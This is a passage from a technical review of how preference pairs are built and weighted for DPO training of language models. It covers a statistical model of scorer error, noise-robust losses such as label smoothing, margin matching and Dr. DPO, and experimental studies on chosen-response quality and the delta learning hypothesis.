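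Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The standard deviations were 15.9 and 14.1 points, because only some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average change was less than half a point with either judge. Such failures were hard to detect from win rates. With a weak judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons while losing more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy.

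The two papers don't necessarily conflict. One selects pairs before training for their joint coverage of the model's parameters, while the other selects prompts and pairs individually by uncertainty and implicit margin, and tests only that one active method. Neither compares random pairing with max-min pairing on a pool that already has scores, so a good result for random pairs in online DPO is not evidence that a developer should ignore the scores. The trace criterion needs no labels and would also work on a scored pool, for example to choose a varied set from the pairs that pass a gap threshold, but the experiments did not include that combination.

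## How scoring errors become wrong labels

Max-min, threshold and random pairing all use the scores to decide which response is chosen, so they all pass the scorer's mistakes on to the trained model. A simple statistical model describes how the number of wrong labels depends on the scorer's reliability and the gap between the two scores in each pair.

### A model of scoring error

Suppose the score S of a response is its true quality Q plus an error E:

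$$S = Q + E, \qquad Q \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\lambda), \qquad E \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1-\lambda)$$

Quality and error are normally distributed and independent of each other and across responses. Their variances add up to 1, so scores and gaps are measured in standard deviations of the scores for one prompt. The scorer's reliability λ is the share of that variance that comes from true quality. With λ = 1 the scorer is perfect, and with λ = 0 its scores are random numbers.

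In this model, the true quality of a response with score S has mean λS and variance λ(1 − λ). If two scores differ by d, the true difference therefore has mean λd and variance 2λ(1 − λ). The label is wrong when the true difference is negative, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid d) = \Phi\Big(-\frac{\lambda d}{\sqrt{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}}\Big) = \Phi\Big(-d\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2(1-\lambda)}}\Big)$$

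where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The pairing rule matters only through d. A max-min pair with a gap of 2 is exactly as likely to have a wrong label as a random pair with a gap of 2.

For a random pair, the true difference and the score difference are normal variables with correlation √λ, and the label is wrong when they have opposite signs. The average over all random pairs is

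$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{\arccos\sqrt{\lambda}}{\pi}$$

The next table applies the two formulas. The threshold keeps pairs whose gap exceeds two standard deviations. The max-min pairs come from pools of five, where the typical gap is 2.33 standard deviations.

| Reliability | Random pair | Gap threshold of 2, average | Max-min, at the typical gap | Max-min, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35% | 18% | 21% | 22% |
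| 0.5 | 25% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 0.05% | 0.05% | about 1% |

The last two columns differ because the gap between the highest and lowest scores varies from prompt to prompt. For a few prompts, all five scores are close together, and the pairs from those prompts account for most of the errors when the scorer is good. A gap threshold removes these pairs.

The pool of eight used earlier, with scores from 9.1 to 2.0, has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. At a reliability of 0.5, the pair scored 7.8 and 7.2 has a 42% chance of a wrong label. The chance is 17% for the pair scored 4.9 and 2.0, and 1% for the max-min pair, scored 9.1 and 2.0.

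Inverting the second formula gives a reliability of cos²(πw) when a share w of the labels on random pairs is wrong. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the share of incorrect or ambiguous preferences at 20% to 40% for both human and machine annotators, which would mean reliabilities from 0.65 down to 0.10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the range for most annotation at 5% to 20%, or reliabilities from 0.98 down to 0.65. The conversion is rough because real datasets do not consist of random pairs from one model's pool and because the people who check the labels also make mistakes.

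### The widest gap gives the most reliable label

In the first formula, the gap d is multiplied by a positive number whenever λ is above zero, so a wrong label becomes less likely as the gap widens, however poor the scorer. Within any one pool, the pair with the highest and lowest scores is therefore the least likely to be labelled wrongly.

Even with a poor scorer, pairs with larger score gaps are less likely to be mislabelled. A scorer with a reliability of 0.05, which is very low, gets 43% of random pairs wrong, 35% of max-min pairs at the typical gap for five responses, and 19% at the typical gap for 200. Its extreme scores are mostly error, but they still carry more information about quality than scores near the middle. If the model held for Xiao and colleagues' experiments, their max-min labels must have become more accurate as the pool grew to 400 responses, so wrong labels could not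 explain the fall in the win rate.

A wide gap does overstate how much better the chosen response is. The expected true difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_1 - Q_2 \mid d] = \lambda d$$

so at a reliability of 0.5, the 7.1-point gap in the example pool corresponds to a true advantage of about 3.6 points. This is regression to the mean. The top scorer in a pool is usually a good response that also had a lucky error, and the bottom scorer a bad one that had an unlucky error. The best of five by score lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in score, but in true quality it lies only √λ times as many standard deviations of quality above the mean. That is 1.04 at a reliability of 0.8, 0.82 at 0.5 and 0.52 at 0.2.

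Reliability is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences in quality, so it is low for prompts whose responses are all about equally good, even if the scorer's errors are no larger there. A gap of two points may therefore reflect a real difference in quality on one prompt and almost none on another. The shrinkage would be harmless if reliability were the same for every prompt, because any method that uses the size of the gap has a scaling constant that could offset λ.

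### The assumptions that would have to fail

The advantage of wide gaps depends on the scoring errors, not on the distribution of true quality. A narrower gap can give a more reliable label only if at least one of the following assumptions fails.

If scoring errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so that the scorer occasionally makes an enormous error, an extreme score is more likely to come from such an error than from an extraordinarily good or bad response. Beyond some point, a more extreme score is then weaker evidence of quality.

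An error that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally cancels out when two scores are compared, so it doesn't affect the label. An error that runs against quality is more dangerous, for example when a scorer rewards padding and the better answers are short. If this effect is strong enough, the higher-scoring response tends to be the worse one, and choosing pairs with a wider score gap makes wrong labels more likely.

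A larger score gap doesn't always make a label more reliable, because some responses are scored with more error than others. Suppose the reliability is 0.5 for ordinary responses, but one response has an odd format that makes the variance of its error nine times as large. If it scores −3 and an ordinary response scores 1, the gap is 4 and the label is wrong 17% of the time. If two ordinary responses score 1 and −1.5, the gap is 2.5 but the label is wrong 4% of the time. Highest-versus-lowest pairing selects responses with large errors too often, because those errors put them at the top or bottom of the pool more often than their quality warrants.

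Whether real scorers break these assumptions is an empirical matter, taken up under "When the scores cannot be trusted".

### How much damage wrong labels do

Estimates of the damage from wrong labels vary widely. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly reversed 20% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the win rate of a DPO-trained model against its starting point fell only from 85.4% to 80.4%. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reversed 10% of the labels in HH Golden, another dataset from Anthropic, and the win rate fell from 87% to 34%.

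The second model was smaller (1 billion parameters against 3 billion), but the kind of error probably mattered more. Xu and colleagues reversed labels based on features of the pair, such as response length. Random reversals partly cancel out over a large dataset, but reversals that follow a pattern consistently train the model towards the same wrong preferences.

### Losses that assume a known flip rate

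A developer can also change the loss instead of the pairs. The methods below assume that each label has been flipped with probability ε. The ordinary DPO loss of a pair with implicit margin z is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and the loss of the same pair with its label reversed is ℓ(−z).

The oldest of these methods, label smoothing, goes back to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO. It mixes the two losses:

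$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

The minimum is at z = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1.4 for ε = 0.2. This keeps margins from growing without limit, but every pair has the same target, whether it is a near-tie or an obvious difference.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, objected that smoothing biases the loss, and proposed to subtract the effect of the flips instead:

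$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If a share ε of the labels is flipped, the average of this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. A correct label contributes (1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z) and a flipped one contributes (1 − ε)ℓ(−z) − εℓ(z). Weighting these by 1 − ε and ε cancels the ℓ(−z) terms and leaves (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z). The correction increases variance, so the method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean data, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

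Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss. Ordinary DPO also reached 0.99 when trained on clean labels.

On pairs built from scores, the corrected loss can fall without limit, whereas the DPO loss levels off at zero. This happens because each pair has one fixed label, and as its margin grows, ℓ(z) approaches zero while ℓ(−z) grows roughly in line with z. The guarantees in *Provably Robust DPO* avoid this problem by assuming bounded parameters. In practice, training stops long before the margin grows that far. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses this more realistic case of a finite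 number of steps, for DPO and several related losses.

### The 2026 correction

Wang and colleagues derive a different loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unbiased}} = -\log\frac{e^{z}+a}{e^{z}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Apart from a constant, this equals −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)], the negative log-probability of the observed label when a share ε of labels is flipped. *Provably Robust DPO* had already given this likelihood in 2024 but did not adopt it, because its average does not equal the clean DPO loss. Even without that property, maximum likelihood with the correct flip rate also recovers the true preferences, given enough data.

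In practice, these losses differ in how much weight they give each pair in the gradient. The table shows the weights for ε = 0.2. A negative z means the model currently orders the pair opposite to its label.

| Loss | z = −4 | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| Bias-corrected (2024) | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
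| Unbiased correction (2026) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Only the 2026 loss gives very little weight to pairs where the model strongly favours the rejected response. This limits the effect of wrong labels once the model has learned enough to rank those pairs correctly, but it also slows correction when the label is right and the model is strongly wrong.

An older loss with a similar effect is Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* after finding that a lower β did not repair DPO when 40% of pairs were swapped. It needs no flip rate:

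$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta'\log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

A pair with a very negative z has little influence on the loss because it adds almost nothing to the average inside the logarithm. The constant β′ controls how strongly the loss discounts such pairs.

Wang and colleagues compared all of these on Llama-3.2-3B, with GPT-5 as the judge. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. The figures are win rates in percent against the starting model, for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts.

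| Loss | Dialogue, 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| Identity Preference Optimization | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| Bias-corrected | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
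| Unbiased correction | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Label smoothing was no better than DPO, while the other corrections helped a great deal when 40% of labels were flipped. On summaries, however, the 2026 loss beat DPO by 14 points before any labels were flipped. Errors in the original data may explain part of this gap, but Identity Preference Optimization did just as well without modelling flips. Some of the advantage over DPO therefore probably comes from something other than correcting wrong labels.

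A developer rarely knows the true flip rate. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still works when this rate is overestimated, which is an advantage over the two earlier corrections. The proof assumes that, without noise, the better response would win every time, so the ideal margin is infinite and an overestimate cannot widen it. If people would split 70 to 30 on a pair even without noise, an overestimate makes the margin too wide.

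### Flip rates that differ between pairs

A single flip rate ε does not suit a scorer, because it is too low for near-ties and too high for wide gaps. At a reliability of 0.5, the error model gives a 36% chance of a wrong label for a gap of half a standard deviation and a 2% chance for a gap of three standard deviations.

Xu and colleagues use the same likelihood as the 2026 correction but give each pair i its own flip probability:

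$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(z_i) + \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-z_i)\big]$$

A logistic regression estimates ε_i, the probability that the label of pair i is wrong, from the lengths of the responses, their log-probabilities and the implicit margin. Training alternates between this regression and the language model. If ε_i exceeds one half, the loss reverses the label.

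Xu and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model, using UltraFeedback pairs with score gaps above 0.5. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model trained with the new loss ordered 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO, 53.9% for label smoothing and 47.7% for the bias-corrected loss. Win rates differed less, at 69.8% for the new loss and 64.4% for DPO. However, the flips were unusually easy to detect because Xu and colleagues reversed a pair whenever a formula based on its features passed a fixed value. A regression on similar features can learn such a rule almost perfectly.

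A developer with scored pairs would not need the regression, because the error model gives each pair's flip probability from its score gap and an estimate of λ. The developer could use that probability directly in this loss, although none of these experiments included this approach.

### Soft labels from the score gap

The closest existing method is margin matching. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replace the fixed smoothing rate with a target that depends on the score gap d:

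$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = p\,\ell(z) + (1-p)\,\ell(-z), \qquad p = \sigma(\gamma d)$$

The minimum lies at z = γd, so a pair with twice the score gap has twice the target margin. The constant γ sets how far to trust the gap. They derive p from the Bradley-Terry model, as the probability that a person would prefer the chosen response, but the error model leads to nearly the same curve. Since Φ(x) is close to σ(1.7x), the chance that a label is correct is approximately σ(γd) with

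$$\gamma \approx 1.7\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2(1-\lambda)}}$$

per standard deviation of the scores. That gives 0.6 for a reliability of 0.2, 1.2 for 0.5 and 2.4 for 0.8. A less reliable scorer calls for a smaller γ and hence softer labels.

The experiments did not artificially flip any labels. On UltraFeedback, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 7.53 on MT-Bench with margin matching, 7.40 with DPO, and 7.12 with label smoothing at 0.1 or 0.2. On SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers scored by users' votes, margin matching reached 7.23 and DPO reached 6.49, below the starting model's 6.84.

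The same study tried ordinary DPO with a minimum score gap. On SHP, results improved steadily as the minimum rose, reaching 7.08 with 57% of the pairs left. On UltraFeedback, filtering gave worse results than using all the pairs. But removing only the 6% of pairs with no gap lowered the score from 7.40 to 6.93, which is hard to explain as an effect of the data. Runs probably differ by several tenths of a point for other reasons, so margin matching's 0.13-point lead on UltraFeedback means little. Its 0.74-point lead on SHP is more convincing, and because votes are a noisy measure of quality, there were more errors for soft labels to correct there.

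*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious variant. It starts from a soft label q, which can come from reward model scores through the Bradley-Terry formula, and shifts it by up to √(ρq(1 − q)) in whichever direction increases the loss. With ρ = 0.1, a soft label of 0.7 moves to 0.84 or 0.56, while one of 0.99 moves by at most 0.03. The loss therefore penalises the model for confident predictions on pairs whose soft label doesn't clearly favour either response.

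### The gap as a target margin or a weight

The score gap can also set a target margin, as in Amini and colleagues' offset, or weight the pair, so that its loss becomes −d log σ(z). Both methods put more emphasis on pairs with wide gaps, whose labels are the most reliable. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared them using UltraFeedback's own scores, with no added flips and six training runs per method. Llama-3.2-3B trained with the gap as a margin beat plain DPO in 61.3% of comparisons, compared with 53.7% when the gap was a weight and 54.9% when every pair had a fixed margin of 1. The judge was a reward model from the UltraFeedback project, so its judgements may reflect the same preferences as the scores. On AlpacaEval 2, the three were hard to tell apart from plain DPO, with length-controlled win rates between 11.0% and 12.4%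 and uncertainties of 0.7 to 1 point.

Their own method doesn't use numerical scores. An annotator judges which of two preferences is stronger, and the model's current margin on the weaker one becomes the target margin for the stronger one. The method had a 62.4% win rate against plain DPO and scored 14.2% on AlpacaEval 2. A rough ordering of preference strengths may therefore be enough, which would suit a scorer whose points are not comparable across prompts.

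The γ-PO method, from *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, also gives every pair its own target, but takes it from the model's implicit margin and ignores the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\gamma\text{-PO}} = -\log\sigma(z-\gamma_i)$$

Each γ_i minimises this same loss plus a penalty, weighted by a constant τ, that keeps the targets nearly equal across pairs. Minimising this sum raises the target for pairs the model already separates well and lowers it for ambiguous ones.

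Its flip test used max-min pairs from pools of five, with a Mistral model and SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO alone had a length-controlled win rate of 29.3% on the original labels, 26.2% with 10% of them flipped and 24.5% with 20% flipped. Adding γ-PO raised the last two figures to 28.2% and 25.9%. These gains are about the size of the benchmark's sampling error. The targets for this model also varied very little, from about 0.23 to 0.28 in the paper's plot. A difference of 0.05 in the target changes a pair's weight by little more than 0.01, so the adjustment seems unlikely to have produced a gain of two points.

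## Mediocre responses marked as chosen

Robust losses and soft labels limit the damage from wrong labels, but they don't help when the label is right and the chosen response is poor. Rules that keep many pairs regularly produce such cases, like the pair scored 4.9 and 2.0 in the example pool. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether training on these pairs limits a model or improves it.

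### Coverage of good responses

One argument that mediocre chosen responses harm training is that the data lacks excellent ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of a high-reward response unchanged if that response appears in no pair. If every chosen response is mediocre, the loss does not directly favour excellent ones.

The proof adjusts the log-probability ratio of each response separately, as if the model stored one number per response. But a language model shares its parameters across all responses, so training on one text changes the probability of many others, which is what lets fine-tuning generalise to new prompts. The theorem therefore shows that there is no direct signal, but there may still be an indirect one.

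In the same idealised setting, a response that appears in the pairs gains probability if it wins more often than the current model predicts. At the start of training, this means winning more pairs than it loses. Under the gap threshold, the 4.9 response wins one pair and loses three, so its probability falls, though its one win slows the fall. The risk of reinforcing a weak response is greater when the whole pool is poor, because the best response wins every pair it appears in, however bad it is.

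### Imitation and extrapolation

A formula from the same paper can be used to argue either side. With chosen and rejected responses drawn independently from p₊ and p₋, as in the earlier reward formula, a fully flexible model minimises the DPO loss at

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1 and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, this reduces to p₊, so the model learns to imitate the chosen responses exactly. The paper's conclusion that DPO is unlikely to produce responses much better than the chosen ones relies on this special case.

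Suppose instead that quality q is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in all three distributions, with an average of 0 for the reference model, −1 for the chosen responses and −2 for the rejected ones. The logarithm of p₊/p₋ is then q plus a constant, and with β = 1 the trained model's average quality is +1, which is better than the reference model's even though the chosen and rejected responses were both worse on average. In general, the new average is the difference between the chosen and rejected averages divided by β, regardless of their absolute level. With β = 0.1 the formula gives an average of 10, far beyond anything the reference model writes, so a real model could not reach it.

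The result changes if the chosen responses are uniformly mediocre, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and everything else the same. A response of quality +1 is then about 17 times as common among the rejected responses as among the chosen ones, and the trained model's average falls to −0.5. The chosen responses are still better on average than the rejected ones, but training pulls the model down towards them. Weak pairs can thus improve a model if better responses are relatively more common on the chosen side all the way up the quality range. A rule that took its chosen responses only from a narrow middle band would break this condition.

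### Varying one side of the pair

To compare the two sides, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example conversations but not on preferences. The prompts came from either UltraFeedback (41,633) or Open Assistant 2 (4,603). Each prompt had five responses from various sources, which a Skywork reward model sorted into tiers from best to worst.

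One set of runs always used the best response as chosen and varied the rejected one. The next table gives percentages averaged over three runs. Win rates are length-controlled and come from AlpacaEval 2. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common falsehoods, and GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics.

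| Dataset | Rejected tier (mean score) | Win rate | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| UltraFeedback | High (−3.22) | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| | Medium (−4.18) | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| | Low (−4.90) | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| | Worst (−8.54) | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
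| Open Assistant 2 | High (−4.80) | 19.6 | 62.7 | 72.1 | 47.5 | 78.4 |
| | Medium (−5.32) | 19.3 | 62.8 | 71.4 | 49.1 | 79.3 |
| | Low (−7.01) | 19.2 | 62.6 | 72.7 | 47.4 | 78.6 |
| | Worst (−8.03) | 20.9 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 48.4 | 78.4 |

The paper reports that the quality of the rejected response had no monotonic effect. This fairly describes the Open Assistant results. On UltraFeedback, however, the win rate, MMLU and IFEval all rose at every step as the rejected response got worse, although the gains were small.

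The other set of runs always rejected the worst response and varied the chosen one:

| Dataset | Chosen tier (mean score) | Win rate | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Low (−4.90) | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| | Medium (−4.18) | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| | High (−3.22) | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| | Best (−0.93) | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
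| Open Assistant 2 | Low (−7.01) | 15.2 | 61.2 | 66.5 | 47.1 | 77.5 |
| | Medium (−5.32) | 17.0 | 61.3 | 70.4 | 48.0 | 78.2 |
| | High (−4.80) | 17.4 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 47.6 | 78.2 |
| | Best (−3.00) | 20.9 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 48.4 | 78.4 |

The quality of the chosen responses affected the win rate more than the quality of the rejected ones. On UltraFeedback, raising the mean chosen score by 4.0 points added 10.7 points to the win rate, while lowering the mean rejected score by 5.3 points added 2.9. On Open Assistant, the corresponding gains were 5.7 and 1.3 points.

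On UltraFeedback, better chosen responses improved the win rate and TruthfulQA the most. On Open Assistant, they raised IFEval by 5.8 points, about as much as the win rate. GSM8K rose by about one point on each dataset. Even the mediocre chosen responses in the low tier raised the win rate above the 12.7% of the model without preference training, but on Open Assistant they lowered IFEval from 74.3% to 66.5%.

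### The same gap at different levels

In the second design, a better chosen response also means a wider score gap. Further runs on UltraFeedback separated the two by holding one of them roughly constant:

| Mean chosen score | Mean score gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

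At a reward gap of about 3.5, runs with better chosen responses scored 8.7 points higher, and at a gap of about 1.4 they scored 7.1 points higher. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap added only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. But when the gap is fixed, a better chosen response comes with a better rejected response, so these runs show the value of better pairs and don't isolate the effect of the chosen responses.

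The same applies to an experiment in *AIR* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained the same Tülu model. They collected eight responses per instruction, four from the model itself and four from other models, and used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score each from 0 to 9. They then formed three groups of pairs with the same distribution of score gaps. The chosen responses scored at least 8 in the first group, exactly 7 in the second and at most 6 in the third. In each DPO run, they trained for one pass over the data.

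The highest group beat the lowest by an average of 9.35 points across six benchmarks. The lead was 9.22 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.1 on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct replaced Llama as the scorer, higher-scoring pairs again gave better results. The groups may also have differed in their prompts, since a prompt whose best response scores 6 can supply pairs only to the lowest group.

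Filtering an ordinary dataset is unlikely to gain 9 points, because that figure comes from comparing extremes. He et al. also built a dataset of 14,000 pairs in stages. After they had limited the score gaps, restricting the dataset to high-scoring responses raised the average on five benchmarks from 42.60 to 43.96.

### The delta learning hypothesis

The opposing view is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are weak. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) define this claim by two conditions in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The chosen response must be no better than what the model can already produce, so that imitating it does not help, and preference training on the pair must still make the model's responses better than the chosen one.

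In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response before training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, lowered this to 4.4 when those responses had three headings. DPO raised it to 81.1 when the chosen responses had three headings and the rejected ones two, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The number fell to 1.1 when the labels were reversed and barely changed when both responses had three headings. DPO had made the model extrapolate far beyond its data, much as the formula above predicts for a small β. Extrapolation is useful if the responses differ in quality, but DPO amplifies superficial differences just as readily.

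The main experiment again started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Geng and colleagues took the 264,806 distinct prompts in the Tülu 3 preference dataset and replaced the responses with those of two small models from the same family. They always marked the larger model's response as chosen, so they needed no scorer. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Trained model's average |
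|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | not applicable | 63.0 |

The original data included responses from models with 70 billion parameters or more, ranked by GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the original data at 4.44 out of 5 on average and those from the 3B Qwen model at 3.98, yet the two datasets worked equally well. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead made little difference.

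The 3B Qwen model was, however, stronger than Tülu on the MATH benchmark. It scored 63.1%, while Tülu scored 31.2% before DPO and 42.6% after, so some of the gain there may have come from imitation. The Llama pair gives cleaner evidence on GSM8K. Its chosen model scored 75.7%, slightly below Tülu's 76.0%, and DPO still raised Tülu to 81.5%.

Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B, to see what limits the effect. Performance improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping much once they matched the level of the model being trained. Two datasets made the model worse than it was before DPO. They paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from another strong model, either 32B or 14B. The probability of both the chosen and rejected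 responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. The correct answers come from a vector θ*, and two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, supply the chosen and rejected labels. The average training step is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

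The component of this step along θ* is positive whenever θ_c is the more accurate teacher, even if the student is better than both. The rest of the step consists of teacher errors, which do harm if they reinforce errors the student already makes. In high dimensions, errors in random directions rarely line up, so most pairs of teachers help. For example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student if the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Training must stop before the student learns too many of the teachers' errors. The assumption of random directions is optimistic, because language models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes.

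### Pairs from only two generators

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, object that two fixed generators differ in habits as well as in quality. Suppose a formatting feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen model's responses and a share p_r of the rejected model's. A classifier that looks only at this feature then identifies the chosen response with accuracy

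$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, a classifier can tell their responses apart with 75% accuracy from bullet points alone. More data does not reduce this accuracy. When many models generate the responses and a judge chooses between them, bullet points appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so they are less informative about which response was chosen.

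They tested this on the prompts of a preference dataset built for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The dataset's original responses came from many models, and a judge ranked them. The table shows the change in each trained model's average over seven benchmarks, in percentage points. The single-pair column averages the results of five generator pairs.

| Trained model | Many generators, judge | Nine generators, no judge | Single pair, no judge |
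|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +1.45 | +0.55 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +2.00 | +0.82 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.54 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Models trained on single-pair data became about 27 percentage points more accurate at identifying the chosen response in training, but they did not become more useful. In the Qwen pairs, the chosen response was the longer one about 82% of the time. The OLMo pairs had no such length difference, but for one of them, a classifier using 11 formatting features could still distinguish chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems fairly well. Curci and colleagues did not remove these features and retrain, so the evidence that they caused the poor results is indirect. The nine-generator data also used different models, ranked by benchmark scores, so it differed in more than diversity.

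Their experiment does not show that weak chosen responses are harmful, because most of the chosen responses came from models far stronger than the ones being trained. In some pairs the rejected responses did too, which resembles the two Qwen datasets that failed for Geng and colleagues.

The results for OLMo 2 are harder to reconcile. With the 3B and 1.5B Qwen responses, Geng and colleagues raised the average score of OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than its original preference data did. Curci and colleagues found an average change of −0.14 points for the one-billion-parameter version, compared with +4.80 with its original data. The two studies differed in model size, generators, loss and the treatment of very long responses. Curci and colleagues discarded any response that reached the length limit. Geng and colleagues suspect that their rejected responses were longer on average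 because the small models sometimes repeated themselves up to that limit. Some of the improvement they found may therefore have come from the model learning to avoid repetition, which it could not have learned from Curci and colleagues' dataset.

### The trained model's level and the source of the responses

The results of the two Tülu studies are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the quality of chosen responses matters when it falls below the trained model's own level. He and colleagues' scorer gave Tülu's own responses an average of 6.69, so chosen responses scoring 6 or less were below the model's usual standard. Geng and colleagues saw a smaller gain when the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than Tülu.

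Above that level, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found further large gains, but Geng and colleagues did not. The choice of benchmarks may explain much of this difference. The first paper's largest gains were in the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, which is only one of the 11 results that Geng and colleagues averaged. A developer who wants a model whose answers a judge prefers therefore has more reason to use excellent chosen responses than one who mainly wants better mathematics.

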